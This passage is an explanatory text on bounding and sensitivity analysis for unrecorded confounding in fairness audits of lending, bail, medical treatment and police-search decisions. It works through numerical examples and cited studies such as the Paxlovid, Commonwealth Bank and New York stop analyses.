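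In *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) study how to check whether a policy for allocating job training is fair. The policy should reach people they call responders, who would find work with training but not without it. Its true positive rate is the share of responders to whom it offers training. Nobody can observe who is a responder, so even a randomised trial, which removes confounding, does not identify this rate. Suppose that 50% of trained participants and 40% of untrained participants find work. Training may have helped 10% of people and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 50% and prevented 40% from finding work.

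The rate becomes identifiable if training never prevents anyone from finding work, an assumption known as monotone treatment response. The share of responders among people of a given type then equals the average effect of training on that type. Suppose a policy offers training to half of a group, and the average effect of training is 15 percentage points in that half and 5 in the other. The policy reaches (0.5 × 15) / (0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 5) = 75% of the responders.

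No data can confirm that the assumption holds, since nobody observes the same person with and without training. It is less plausible for some programmes, such as a long course that might keep people from looking for work. Kallus and Zhou therefore let the analyst assume a cap on the share of people of each type whom the programme harms, and they derive sharp bounds for any cap. With a cap of 5% in the example, the policy could reach between 60% and 80% of the responders.

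They tested the method on a French trial of about 7,950 job-seekers, 3,385 of them in a public counselling programme and the rest in a control group. The programme raised employment by 2.3 percentage points on average. Few people were responders, meaning they would find work only with the programme, so allowing for even a little harm to others made the bounds on the true positive rate (the share of responders given a place) wide. Under a policy that targeted people by their predicted benefit, there appeared to be little or no gap in true positive rates by nationality or gender. Responders aged 26 or over seemed less likely to get a place than younger ones, by as much as 10 percentage points.

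### Measuring risk before anyone could be treated

Sometimes there is a period in which nobody received the treatment. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, use such a period to study what share of the patients who would die without a new drug receive it, and whether this share differs between groups. Every patient's outcome without the drug is visible before the drug arrives, so an analyst can estimate the risk of death for each type of patient. Once some patients are treated, nobody can see what would have happened to them without the drug.

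The risk of dying untreated limits how badly doctors can have chosen whom to treat. Suppose that 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50 of the 100. At most 10 of the treated patients did not need the drug, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 patients who needed it got it. The treatment rate among those 90 is therefore between 44% and 56%, whatever the doctors knew.

The bounds are less useful when fewer patients are at risk. A diagram in the paper sets both the treatment rate and the death rate at 30%, so out of ten patients, doctors treat three and three would die. The treated patients could be the same three who would die, or the two groups could have no one in common, so the rate being bounded could be anything from 0% to 100%.

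The diagram then divides the patients by a recorded characteristic, with one treated patient on the first side and two on the second. Suppose the first side has two patients, both of whom would die without the drug, and the second has eight, one of whom would die without it. The treated patient on the first side needed the drug, and at most one of the two treated patients on the second side did. Doctors have therefore treated either one or two of the three patients who needed the drug, so the rate is between 33% and 67%.

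Recorded characteristics help here because the analyst knows how many people of each type were treated and how many were at risk, and can rule out overlaps between the two groups that would be impossible for that type. They do not narrow the bounds on overall default risk in this way. A lender can compute bounds for each type of applicant, but the widths of those bounds average to the overall share refused.

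Byun and colleagues applied the method to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, using data on 87,584 patients from before it was available and 77,412 from after. Doctors prescribed it to 12.7% of White patients, 8.1% of Black patients and 15.7% of Asian patients. Death rates before the drug were 1.2%, 1.7% and 1.0% respectively. Because so few patients would have died without the drug, the worst-case bounds could not rule out that the treated patients in each group included everyone who would have died, or none of them.

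They obtained a result only by assuming a limit on how much the unrecorded variable could matter. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, they capped the ratio between the treatment rates of those who would die untreated and those who would not. For any cap up to 1.11, Black patients who would have died untreated were less likely to get the drug than White patients who would have died untreated. The same was true relative to Asian patients for any cap up to 1.21. For comparison, having diabetes changed a patient's predicted chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. The finding for Black and White patients is therefore assured only if the unrecorded variable mattered little more than diabetes did. A doctor's impression of how ill someone looked could easily matter more than diabetes did.

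The method also assumes that the risk for each type of patient stayed the same between the two periods, but a new variant of the virus or a vaccination campaign could change that risk. It works only when the outcome of interest is what happens without the treatment. A bank, for example, cannot learn default risk from a period before it made loans, because nobody had a loan to default on.

### Comparing two policies directly

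An organisation often needs to know only whether a model would do better than its current decisions, rather than how accurate the model is. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that the bounds on the difference in performance between two decision policies can be much narrower than the bounds on either policy's performance, because some of the missing outcomes affect both equally.

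Take the model that approves 500 of the officer's 600 borrowers in group A and 100 of the refused applicants. Count a decision as correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. Assume that 10 of the 100 borrowers whom the model drops had defaulted, the same rate as for the rest. With *s* and *t* as before, the numbers of correct decisions per 1,000 applicants are:

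Officer: 540 + (100 − *s*) + (300 − *t*) = 940 − *s* − *t*

Model: 450 + 10 + *s* + (300 − *t*) = 760 + *s* − *t*

The officer's accuracy lies between 54% and 94%, and the model's between 46% and 86%. The term *t* appears in both lines and cancels, so the 300 people whom both policies refuse don't affect the comparison, whatever they would have done. The difference is 2*s* − 180, which puts the model between 18 points worse and 2 points better. Subtracting one accuracy range from the other misses this cancellation and gives a much wider range, from 48 points worse to 32 points better. The model is more accurate only if more than 90 of its 100 new borrowers would repay, which means they must repay more often than the 100 it dropped.

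Guerdan and colleagues prove that the gain grows with the uncertainty about the people whom both policies refuse. There is no gain when the measure is the share of approved applicants who repay, because that measure leaves out everyone whom both policies refuse.

Guerdan and colleagues report that, even with cancellation, the bounds on a difference tend to be uninformative without further assumptions. Their main application uses about 48,000 records from a synthetic version of a real dataset on a programme of extra care for high-risk patients. They capped the strength of the unrecorded variable and compared doctors' existing decisions, made with the help of a risk score, with a rule that used predicted cost alone. The measure was the proportion of patients left out of the programme who did not need it. When they bounded the difference directly, the cost-only rule was worse in every subgroup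 except White patients under 65. Calculating a separate range for each policy and subtracting supported that conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over. Because the data were synthetic, the study demonstrates the method better than it evaluates the programme.

### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

Manski argued in 1988 that bounds on selectively observed outcomes are often informative and not hard to estimate, contrary to what he said economists generally thought. The bounds are narrow when few outcomes are missing. Suppose a lender approves 95% of each group, and 5% of approved borrowers default in group A and 20% in group B. If every applicant were approved, the default rate would be between 4.75% and 9.75% in group A and between 19% and 24% in group B. Group B is therefore riskier by at least 9 percentage points, whatever the unrecorded variable was.

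The bounds are less useful in the lending example, where the range for the gap between the groups is 100 points wide and doesn't show which group is riskier. The complaint that worst-case bounds are too wide is often correct when approval rates are low or when the outcome is as rare as death was among the Paxlovid patients.

The width of these bounds does not justify preferring a more precise answer from the same records, because the extra precision comes from an assumption. Assuming no unrecorded confounding gives a default risk of 10% for both groups, but without that assumption, group B's risk could lie anywhere in a range of 60 points. Molinari recommends starting from the bounds and adding assumptions one at a time, reporting how much each one narrows the range, so readers can see which ones the conclusion depends on.

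Manski also suggested using bounds, even wide ones, to check statistical models that fill in missing outcomes. If a lender's model implied an overall default risk of 5% in group A, the lender would know the model was wrong, because 6% of all applicants in that group had already defaulted.

These bounds are enough for some decisions. Suppose a lender would withdraw a product from a group only if more than half of its applicants would default. The lender would keep the product for group A, where the upper bound is 46%. To justify keeping it for group B, where the upper bound is 64%, the lender would have to argue that the refused applicants' default risk could not have been higher than about 77%.

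## How strong the unrecorded variable would have to be

The lender would withdraw its product from group B only if more than about 77% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, about 7.7 times the rate among approved applicants. A lender may be able to rule out a ratio that high even if it doesn't know whether the true ratio is 1, 2 or 3.

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a conclusion changes as the unrecorded variable (U) gets stronger. The analyst caps U's strength with a number called the sensitivity parameter. At its lowest value, there is no unrecorded confounding, and the records give a single answer. Raising the value widens the range of possible answers until it reaches the worst-case bounds. The breakdown point is the smallest value at which a conclusion no longer follows, such as 7.7 for the lender's decision. Different models cap different things, so a value of 3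 can allow stronger confounding in one model than in another.

### Smoking and lung cancer

In their work on bail, Jung and colleagues trace sensitivity analysis back at least to Cornfield and colleagues (1959), who studied the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the cancer risk of non-smokers. Some sceptics, including the statistician R. A. Fisher, suggested that an inherited trait might both make people want to smoke and cause cancer. Cornfield and colleagues worked out how common such a trait would have to be to explain the difference in risk.

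Suppose that smoking is harmless and that the trait raises the risk of cancer from *b* to *a*. Let *p*₁ be the share of smokers who have the trait and *p*₀ the share of non-smokers. The ratio of the two groups' risks is then:

[*p*₁*a* + (1 − *p*₁)*b*] / [*p*₀*a* + (1 − *p*₀)*b*] ≤ *p*₁ / *p*₀

The two sides are equal only if *b* is zero, meaning that nobody without the trait gets lung cancer. To produce a ninefold difference in risk, the trait must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it. If 12% of non-smokers had it, the trait could not explain the difference, because 9 × 12% is more than 100%.

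After this calculation, sceptics had to defend a specific and very strong hidden trait instead of just pointing out that one might exist, although the calculation did not prove that smoking causes cancer. The argument was powerful because the observed ratio was so large. In the lending example, the officer approves group A only 1.5 times as often as group B, so a much weaker unrecorded variable could explain the difference.

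### Capping the difference in outcomes

The most direct model for selective labels caps how much the refused applicants' risk can differ from that of the approved applicants. Rambachan and colleagues call these caps nonparametric outcome bounds. For applicants with recorded characteristics *x*, the analyst chooses two numbers and assumes that:

Γ_low × risk among the approved(*x*) ≤ risk among the refused(*x*) ≤ Γ_high × risk among the approved(*x*)

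Setting both numbers to 1 means assuming no unrecorded confounding. Suppose the auditor in the lending example believes that refused applicants are between 1 and 3 times as risky as approved ones. Their default risk is then between 10% and 30%, and the overall risks are:

Group A: from 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 10% = 10% to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%

Group B: from 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 10% = 10% to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%

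These ranges are far narrower than the worst-case bounds of 6% to 46% and 4% to 64%. World 2, where the officer simply favours group A, is at the bottom of both ranges, and World 1, where the officer acts on a good sign missing from the file, is at the top.

The range for the gap between the groups also depends on whether the ratio can differ between them. If it can, group B's risk could be anything from 8 percentage points lower than group A's to 12 points higher. If the same ratio *r* applies to both, the gap is 2*r* − 2 points, which lies between 0 and 4. An auditor might defend a common ratio by pointing out that one officer handled all the applications. But assuming a common ratio rules out the possibility that the officer could judge one group's prospects better than the other's, which is itself a plausible source of unfairness.

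With a common ratio, the conclusion that both groups are equally risky has a breakdown point of 1, the lowest possible, because any higher ratio makes group B riskier. The conclusion that fewer than a quarter of group B would default has a breakdown point of 3.5, so the same records support it much more firmly than the first.

Caps on outcomes suit cases where people have some experience of what the missing outcomes might be. Lenders have long guessed the default rate of refused applicants by multiplying the rate among accepted ones by a rough factor. Kleinberg and colleagues varied a similar assumption about detained defendants in a 2018 study of bail. Rambachan and colleagues let the cap vary with the recorded characteristics, so that types of applicant with a low observed risk also get a low cap. A cap set as a ratio works less well for common outcomes. If 40% of accepted applicants default,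 a cap of three times that rate allows a risk of 120%, so it imposes no limit.

### Capping the influence on the decision

Older models limit how strongly the unrecorded variable, U, can have influenced the decision. They use odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 60% chance of approval is odds of 1.5.

Rosenbaum's model compares two people with the same recorded characteristics. If π₁ and π₂ are their chances of being selected once U is taken into account, the analyst assumes that:

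1/Γ ≤ [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] ≤ Γ

The textbook chapter *Selection on Unobservables* explains that Γ = 1 means both members of a matched pair were equally likely to receive the treatment. If Γ is 2 and exactly one of them received it, each had between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of being the one treated.

This model suits studies that match people in pairs and observe what happened to both. In a hypothetical study of 100 pairs, each pair has a smoker and a similar non-smoker, exactly one of whom developed cancer. In 75 pairs it was the smoker. If smoking were harmless and Γ were 1, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a million times. If smoking were harmless and Γ were 2, the smoker could have the cancer in up to two thirds of pairs on average, and the chance of reaching 75 pairs could be as high as about 5%. If Γ were 3, a harmless habit could produce 75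 such pairs on average. A researcher using the conventional 5% threshold would report a breakdown point of about 2.

The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, compares each person with everyone who has the same record. Let *e*(*x*) be the share of applicants with recorded characteristics *x* whom the officer approves, and π the chance of approval for one such applicant once U is taken into account. The analyst assumes that:

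1/Λ ≤ [π / (1 − π)] / [*e*(*x*) / (1 − *e*(*x*))] ≤ Λ

This model suits large datasets with many recorded variables because the analyst can estimate *e*(*x*) with any prediction method and does not need to form pairs.

In the lending example, the analyst can treat the true outcome as the unrecorded information. By Bayes' rule, a cap of Λ = 3 means that default is at most three times as common among refused applicants as among approved ones, and at least a third as common. The refused applicants' risk is therefore between 3.3% and 30%, which gives an overall risk of 7.3% to 18% in group A and 6% to 22% in group B. The upper ends are the risks in World 1, so 3 is the smallest cap consistent with World 1. Unlike the outcome bounds of 1 to 3, this model also allows for an officer who refused the safer applicants.

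The cap an analyst needs depends on whether it limits the influence of the sign the officer sees or of the outcome, default. In World 1, the officer approves everyone who has the good sign and nobody who lacks it, so no finite cap on the sign's influence would be high enough. But the sign predicts default imperfectly, so the officer still approves 60 would-be defaulters in group A and refuses 120. Their odds of approval are 0.5, a third of the group's overall odds of 1.5, so a cap of 3 on the outcome's influence is enough. An analyst who asks loan officers how much weight they give to what they see could easily conclude that 3 is far too low, even though it is enough for the question about default.

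Calculations under the marginal model can also produce bounds that are wider than necessary. One standard method weights each approved applicant by one divided by their chance of approval, so that each also represents similar applicants whom the officer refused. In group A, a cap of 3 allows weights from 1.22 to 3. Suppose all 60 defaulters get a weight of 3 and all 540 repayers get a weight of 1.22. The defaulters then represent 180 people out of 840, or 21%. But 1,000 people applied, so these weights cannot be right. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2022) shows how to require that the weights match the known population, which gives sharp bounds. The repayers' weights must then rise until the total is 1,000, which lowers the upper bound to 18%.

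| Model, with its parameter set to 3 | Default risk, group A | Default risk, group B | Setting that just admits World 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants 1 to 3 times as risky | 10% to 18% | 10% to 22% | 3 |
| Marginal sensitivity model | 7.3% to 18% | 6% to 22% | 3 |
| Rosenbaum's odds ratio | 7.4% to 16% | 6.1% to 19% | 3.86 |

Rosenbaum's cap of 3 is stricter than the marginal cap of 3 because it limits how far apart any two applicants can be, while the marginal cap limits how far each applicant can be from the average.

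Rambachan and colleagues prefer to cap outcomes because it is hard to reason about how unrecorded information affected the decisions of judges, doctors or managers. In lending, this is harder still because applicants also choose whether to accept an offer. Choosing between models is less of a commitment because they also show how to convert a cap on decisions under each of the main models into a cap on outcomes.

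### What it takes to explain a gap away

An auditor may be less interested in default risk than in whether an unrecorded variable could account for the gap in approvals. VanderWeele and Ding proposed a single number for such questions in 2017, the E-value, which extends Cornfield's reasoning. Suppose U is *a* times as common in group A as in group B, and multiplies the chance of approval by *b*. It can then account for an approval ratio of at most *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1). The E-value is the answer when *a* and *b* are equal and just large enough to explain the whole of an observed ratio *R*:

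E-value = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

For the approval ratio of 1.5, an unrecorded variable could account for the entire gap if it were about 2.37 times (1.5 + √0.75) as common in group A and made approval about 2.37 times as likely.

But U's associations with group and with approval do not both have to reach 2.37. In World 1, the good sign is only 1.5 times as common in group A, yet it explains the whole gap. Nobody without the sign gets a loan, so the ratio of approval rates with and without it is infinite. A reader who knew that no relevant characteristic was more than twice as common in one group might see that 2 is below 2.37 and wrongly conclude that there was discrimination.

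The E-value also depends on whether the auditor compares approvals or refusals. Suppose a bank approves 95% of one group and 90% of another. The ratio of approval rates is 1.06, with an E-value of about 1.3. The ratio of refusal rates is 2, with an E-value of about 3.4. The decisions are the same, but the gap looks much more robust to an unrecorded variable when the auditor compares refusals. The E-value is most useful when a reader has only a published ratio and no access to the data. Because it is calculated from that ratio alone, it contains no information about whether a variable of the required strength is likely to exist.

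Many audits use linear regression, for which Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) proposed the robustness value in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*. It uses partial R², the share of the variation left over after accounting for the recorded variables that a further variable explains. Let R² be the partial R² of group membership with the decision, and let *f*² = R² / (1 − R²). Then:

robustness value = ½ × (√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²)

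The robustness value is the share of the remaining variation in both group membership and the decision that an unrecorded variable would have to explain to reduce the estimated gap to zero. In the lending example, group explains 4% of the variation in approvals, and the robustness value is about 18%. As with the E-value, a weaker link to group membership can be offset by a stronger link to the decision, or the reverse. For example, the good sign in World 1 explains only 4% of the variation in group membership but all of the variation in approvals. Analysts can calculate the robustness value from an ordinary regression table because it depends only on *f*², which is the squared t-statistic divided by the degrees of freedom.

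### Loans at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied caps on outcomes to 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The figures come from the May 2024 version of their paper and may differ in the published version, which Rambachan (2026) lists as forthcoming in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*. The loans were for up to AU$50,000, with a median of AU$10,000 and a median offered interest rate of 14.9%. People took them out for purposes such as buying used cars, paying for weddings and funerals, and refinancing other debts.

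The bank funded about a third of the applications, meaning that it approved the loan and the applicant accepted the terms. Within five months, 2.0% of the funded loans had defaulted. The records contain income, occupation and credit history with the bank, but they may lack other reasons why a loan was not funded. For example, an applicant may have declined the bank's offer because a competitor made a better one, and that better offer could also be a sign that the applicant was likely to repay.

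Rambachan and colleagues assumed throughout that unfunded applicants were at least as risky as funded ones with the same recorded characteristics, and varied the upper cap. They first built a cautious credit score that predicts the highest risk compatible with the cap:

highest risk(*x*) = risk among the funded(*x*) × [1 + share unfunded(*x*) × (Γ_high − 1)]

They compared the cautious score with a benchmark score that predicts risk among funded applicants only. With a cap of 2, 18.7% of applicants in the fifth of the benchmark's ten equal bands moved into either the three lowest or the three highest bands. In the third-lowest band, 13.8% moved to the riskier half of the cautious score, and in the eighth band, 4.7% moved to the safer half. If the bank funded only the least risky third of applications, the choice of score would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants.

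The cautious score also gave weight to the number of credit card applications, which had no weight in the benchmark. The weights on occupation and recent late payments differed considerably between the two, while income and the credit bureau score had no weight in either.

The order changes because the cautious score penalises types of applicant whom the bank rarely funded. With a cap of 2, the formula multiplies the observed risk by 1.1 for a type the bank funded 90% of the time and by 1.9 for a type it funded 10% of the time. In the lending example, the score would give group A a risk of 14% and group B a risk of 16%, although approved applicants in both groups default equally often. If World 2 is the true one, group B's extra risk comes entirely from the officer's favouritism, so a score that is robust to unrecorded confounding in this sense can carry past discrimination forward.

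Rambachan and colleagues then asked how well a score trained on funded loans would perform on everyone who applied. If there was no unrecorded confounding, they reported a mean squared error (the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome) of 0.143. With a cap of 2, the error was between 0.138 and 0.182. The AUC was 0.637 without unrecorded confounding. With a cap of 1.5, it was between 0.575, which would be only slightly better than guessing, and 0.705.

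The reported errors appear to be square roots of the mean squared error. A mean squared error of 0.143 would be surprisingly large when only 2% of loans default. A score that gave everyone a risk of 2% would have a mean squared error of 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, and the square root of that is 0.14. The upper bound of 0.182 also fits. If unfunded applicants defaulted twice as often as funded ones, the overall default rate would be about a third of 2% plus two thirds of 4%, or 3.3%, and the square of 0.182 is 0.033. The slight fall in the lower bound is harder to explain, because additional defaults reduce the squared error only where the predicted risk is above 50%.

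The main fairness result compares applicants below and above the median income. Without unrecorded confounding, the error was 0.169 for the lower-income group, 24% higher than the 0.136 for the higher-income group. The two groups' error ranges do not overlap until the cap reaches 1.69, so for any smaller cap the score is less accurate for lower-income applicants, whatever the unrecorded variable was. Disputing the disparity would require arguing that at least some unfunded applicants were 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same record.

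That breakdown point is the same whether or not the figures are square roots, because taking square roots doesn't change which of two positive numbers is larger. It is also cautious in one respect, because it allows the unrecorded variable to have a different effect in each group. The errors would be equal at 1.69 only if unfunded applicants were much riskier than funded ones in the higher-income group but hardly riskier in the lower-income group. If the ratio were the same in both groups, both errors would rise together, and it could take a much stronger variable to make them equal.

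Yet the disparity may have little to do with how useful the score is for each group. If the figures are square roots, an uninformative score would produce an error of about 0.169 in a group where 2.9% of loans default, and about 0.136 where 1.9% do. Most of the gap could therefore come from a higher default rate among lower-income borrowers. The AUC, which measures only ranking, was almost the same for both groups, at 0.616 for lower incomes and 0.603 for higher ones. With a cap of just 1.25, the AUC ranged from 0.581 to 0.654 for lower incomes and from 0.567 to 0.653 for higher ones, so the ranges overlapped almost completely. The choice of fairness metric therefore affected the conclusion more than any plausible value of the cap did.

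### Police searches in New York

Sensitivity analysis can also test a finding of discrimination. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) uses 2.2 million pedestrian stops by the New York Police Department between 2008 and 2011 to examine whether officers searched people of some racial groups for weapons more often than people of other groups who were equally likely to be carrying one.

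The usual test for discrimination is a regression of the decision on race and every other recorded variable. A relevant variable may be missing, but the test can also hide discrimination if it includes variables that should not matter. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little relation to job performance. Controlling for diplomas would have made the disparity look smaller and concealed the policy at issue.

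They therefore proposed a three-step method called risk-adjusted regression. The analyst first uses all the recorded variables, including race, to estimate each person's risk, here the chance that a search would find a weapon. The analyst then compares search rates between groups while controlling only for this estimated risk, so that a variable counts only to the extent that it predicts a weapon. Finally, the analyst examines how an unrecorded variable could change the result, which is necessary because the risk estimates come only from people whom the police searched.

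In the lending example, a model trained on approved applicants gives both groups the same estimated risk, so the comparison would show that the odds of approval are 2.25 times as high in group A. That finding is correct in World 2, but in World 1 the good sign explains the entire difference in odds.

Another common approach, the outcome test, compares how often decisions succeed. If loans to a minority are repaid more often than other loans, the lender may be holding that minority to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues show that this inference can fail. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A lender that approves everyone with at least a 90% chance applies the same rule to both groups, but its Black borrowers repay more often. In the earlier lending example, the test would show no double standard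 in either world, because the default rate among approved applicants is 10% in both groups.

Jung and colleagues found that officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with a similar estimated risk of carrying a weapon. The disparities were substantially larger than in a standard regression with all the recorded variables, and they appeared robust to substantial unrecorded confounding. But the estimates relied partly on the officers' own descriptions of behaviour, and prejudice could have influenced what they recorded as well as whom they searched.

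For the last step, they adapted Rosenbaum and Rubin's 1983 method, in which U is binary, so each person either has some characteristic or lacks it. Three numbers describe the characteristic: how common it is, how much it affects the decision and how much it affects the outcome. The analyst has to choose all three because none can be estimated from the records.

Suppose that in group A of the lending example, half the applicants have a good sign, the officer approves them twice as often as the others, and applicants without the sign are three times as likely to default. The officer must then approve 80% of applicants with the sign and 40% of those without it to match the recorded approval rate of 60%. The default risks must be 6% with the sign and 18% without it to match the 10% default rate among approved applicants. The overall default risk is therefore 12%, compared with 10% if the sign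 had no effect on default. Both versions fit the records perfectly, so analysts repeat the calculation for many combinations of these assumptions and report the range of answers. They may need different values for each group.

### Forecasting the effects of a bail policy

Varying three parameters can produce a wide range of results in which likely and unlikely combinations count equally. In *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung and colleagues average over the possibilities instead. They studied rules for deciding whether to release defendants without payment or require bail, and wanted to forecast how many defendants would fail to appear in court if judges followed a given rule. Their data covered 165,055 cases of nonviolent offences from a large American city between 2010 and 2015.

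Unrecorded information, such as a defendant's demeanour, can distort this forecast only in cases where the rule and the judge disagree, because the outcomes of the other cases are on record. A rule that disagrees with past decisions in 5% of cases is therefore much less exposed to this distortion than one that disagrees in half.

The unrecorded variable in this model is continuous. It affects the judge's decision, the chance of appearing after release and the chance of appearing when bail is required. Jung and colleagues grouped defendants by estimated risk and let the strength of each effect differ between groups. They gave each strength a prior distribution, which represents how plausible each value is before the analyst looks at the data. The model then combines these priors with the records and gives little weight to values that fit poorly.

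They tested the model on synthetic datasets based on the real cases, where they knew what every defendant would have done under either decision. The model accurately recovered the effects of different bail rules under varied conditions and did better than the older method of sweeping over parameters. The results changed little with different priors.

These tests could not establish how closely the information real judges use resembles the simulated information. Averaging also makes the result depend on the prior in a way that a simple range does not. If two strengths of U fit the records equally well, adding more cases does not change their relative plausibility from what the prior assigned. In the lending example, an analyst who began by thinking World 1 twice as likely as World 2 would still think so after a million applications.

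## Choosing a plausible strength for a variable nobody measured

An analyst who has found a breakdown point still has to judge whether the unrecorded variable (U) could be that strong. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) describes this as the main difficulty in sensitivity analysis, and the analyst cannot settle it from the records.

Relative judgements are often easier. A loan officer may have no idea whether an odds ratio of 2 is large, but may be sure that nothing applicants say on the phone matters as much as their income. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study from the travel company Booking.com, recommends benchmarking for this situation. This method, also called calibration, involves measuring how strong the recorded variables are and judging U's strength against theirs.

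### Treating a recorded variable as if it were missing

The analyst removes one recorded variable and re-estimates everyone's chance of selection without it. The change in the estimates shows how strongly that variable would have distorted the comparison if nobody had recorded it. The analyst expresses this change on the same scale as the sensitivity parameter, repeats this for other variables, and compares the results with the breakdown point.

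Suppose that in group A of the lending example, half the applicants have a steady job, and the officer approves 75% of them and 45% of the others. The overall approval rate is still 60%. The odds of approval are 3 with a steady job and 0.82 without one, but an analyst who drops job status sees odds of 1.5 for everybody. Dropping job status changes the odds by a factor of up to 2, so a steady job has a strength of 2 in the marginal sensitivity model. Suppose also that 10% of approved borrowers default, whether or not they have a steady job. If U is no stronger than a steady job, the default risk in group A is between 8% and 14%. That would rule out World 1, where the officer acts on an unrecorded good sign and the risk is 18%.

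This benchmark covers only U's influence on the decision, not its link to the outcome. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) benchmarks both for data where outcomes are recorded only for selected cases, as with loans. The analyst measures how much each recorded variable adds to the prediction of outcomes, how much it affects selection, and whether the two effects reinforce each other. They can then ask, for example, whether U could plausibly explain more than 5% of the remaining variation in outcomes.

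### Heart catheters in intensive care

*Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (Baitairian et al., 2026) reanalysed data on 5,735 critically ill patients in five US hospitals. Doctors had given some of them a right heart catheter, a tube for monitoring the heart, within 24 hours of their arrival in intensive care. These patients were less likely to survive than others with similar records. The catheter may have harmed them, or doctors may have chosen patients who looked sicker than their records suggested.

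At 30 days, the range of possible effects included zero once the cap in the marginal sensitivity model reached about 1.2. Baitairian and colleagues then dropped each recorded variable in turn. A selection of the results shows how low that breakdown point is:

| Variable dropped | Strength |
|---|---|
| Immunosuppression | 1.07 |
| Sex | 1.08 |
| Age | 1.19 |
| *Breakdown point* | *1.2* |
| Temperature | 1.35 |
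| *Median of all 55 entries* | *1.63* |
| Mean blood pressure | 4.86 |
| Albumin level in the blood | 19.5 |
| Ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen inhaled | 35.6 |

The researchers split categories such as type of insurance, which turned the 47 recorded variables into 55 entries. Of those entries, 46 were stronger than the breakdown point. Something the doctors noticed but did not record could account for the apparent harm even if it mattered less than the patient's temperature. Baitairian and colleagues conclude that the data do not establish harm.

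The highest values warrant some caution because each is the largest change in odds for any patient, which a few unusual patients can produce. They can still be compared directly with the breakdown point, because the marginal model also limits the largest change.

The second dataset in the same paper shows how much a yardstick can depend on how it is estimated. It covers 686 breast cancer patients, some of whom took the drug tamoxifen in addition to chemotherapy. An earlier analysis by Lee and colleagues (2024) quoted an expert who expected any unrecorded confounding to be weaker than tumour size, whose strength they put at 1.17. Baitairian and colleagues put it at 2.05, and attribute the difference to cross-fitting, which predicts each patient's values with a model trained on other patients. Their main method gave a breakdown point of 1.47 for the drug's benefit at five years, so the expert's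 judgement would support the benefit with the first yardstick but not with the second. Allowing for sampling error lowered the breakdown point to 1.09, below both estimates of tumour size's strength.

### Why U may be stronger than the yardstick

In the lending example, a steady job's strength of 2 does not rule out World 1, although it seemed to. The good sign in World 1 could be present in 75% of applicants with a steady job and 45% of the others. The officer would then approve exactly the people who had the sign. The records would be the same as before, so the benchmark would still be 2, even though the sign completely determined the decision.

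*Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) makes the general point that benchmarks imply no bound on the actual unrecorded variable. To get one, the analyst has to assume that U is exchangeable with the recorded variables, or roughly, that it could just as well have been one of them. This assumption is doubtful for human decisions. Banks, for example, design their forms around facts that are easy to standardise and leave the rest to officers' discretion, so a variable may be missing from the file because it is a different kind of information from the recorded ones.

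The benchmark also depends on which variables the organisation recorded and how the analyst uses them. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, point out that dropping one variable at a time can mislead when several are similar. If a file contains both salary and job grade, dropping salary changes little because job grade carries most of the same information. Dropping both together would give a larger and more realistic benchmark. McClean and colleagues also warn that analysts could choose weak variables to make a result look robust.

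McClean and colleagues propose building the comparison with recorded confounding into the model itself, by assuming that unrecorded confounding is at most Γ times as large. The analyst then has to state which variables define recorded confounding, and the final range can include the uncertainty in estimating it. They found that including this uncertainty can make a result look either more or less robust. The analyst still has to choose a value for Γ, because the data do not provide one.

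Even a correct belief about how strong an unrecorded variable is relative to a recorded one can lead to a wrong estimate. Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024), in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, simulated a recorded variable and an unrecorded variable, U, with equally strong effects. The distortion from U varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.063, but dropping the recorded variable gave an estimate of 0.012. This procedure measures the recorded variable's effect while U is still missing, whereas the analyst needs U's effect after accounting for the recorded variable. A formal version of benchmarking, based on Cinelli and Hazlett's work, corrects for this difference and gave 0.065.

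Huang and colleagues used the formal version on New York police stops from 2003 to 2013. They estimated that police were 1.38 times as likely to use force against Black people in a precinct where 20% of residents were Black as in one where 80% were. The strongest of the 18 recorded variables was whether the officers were in uniform. The pattern held when they assumed a U twice as strong as this variable. This is useful evidence that a moderate U doesn't explain the pattern, but a person's behaviour before the stop could matter much more than twice as much as whether the officers were in uniform.

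### When the parameter itself is misleading

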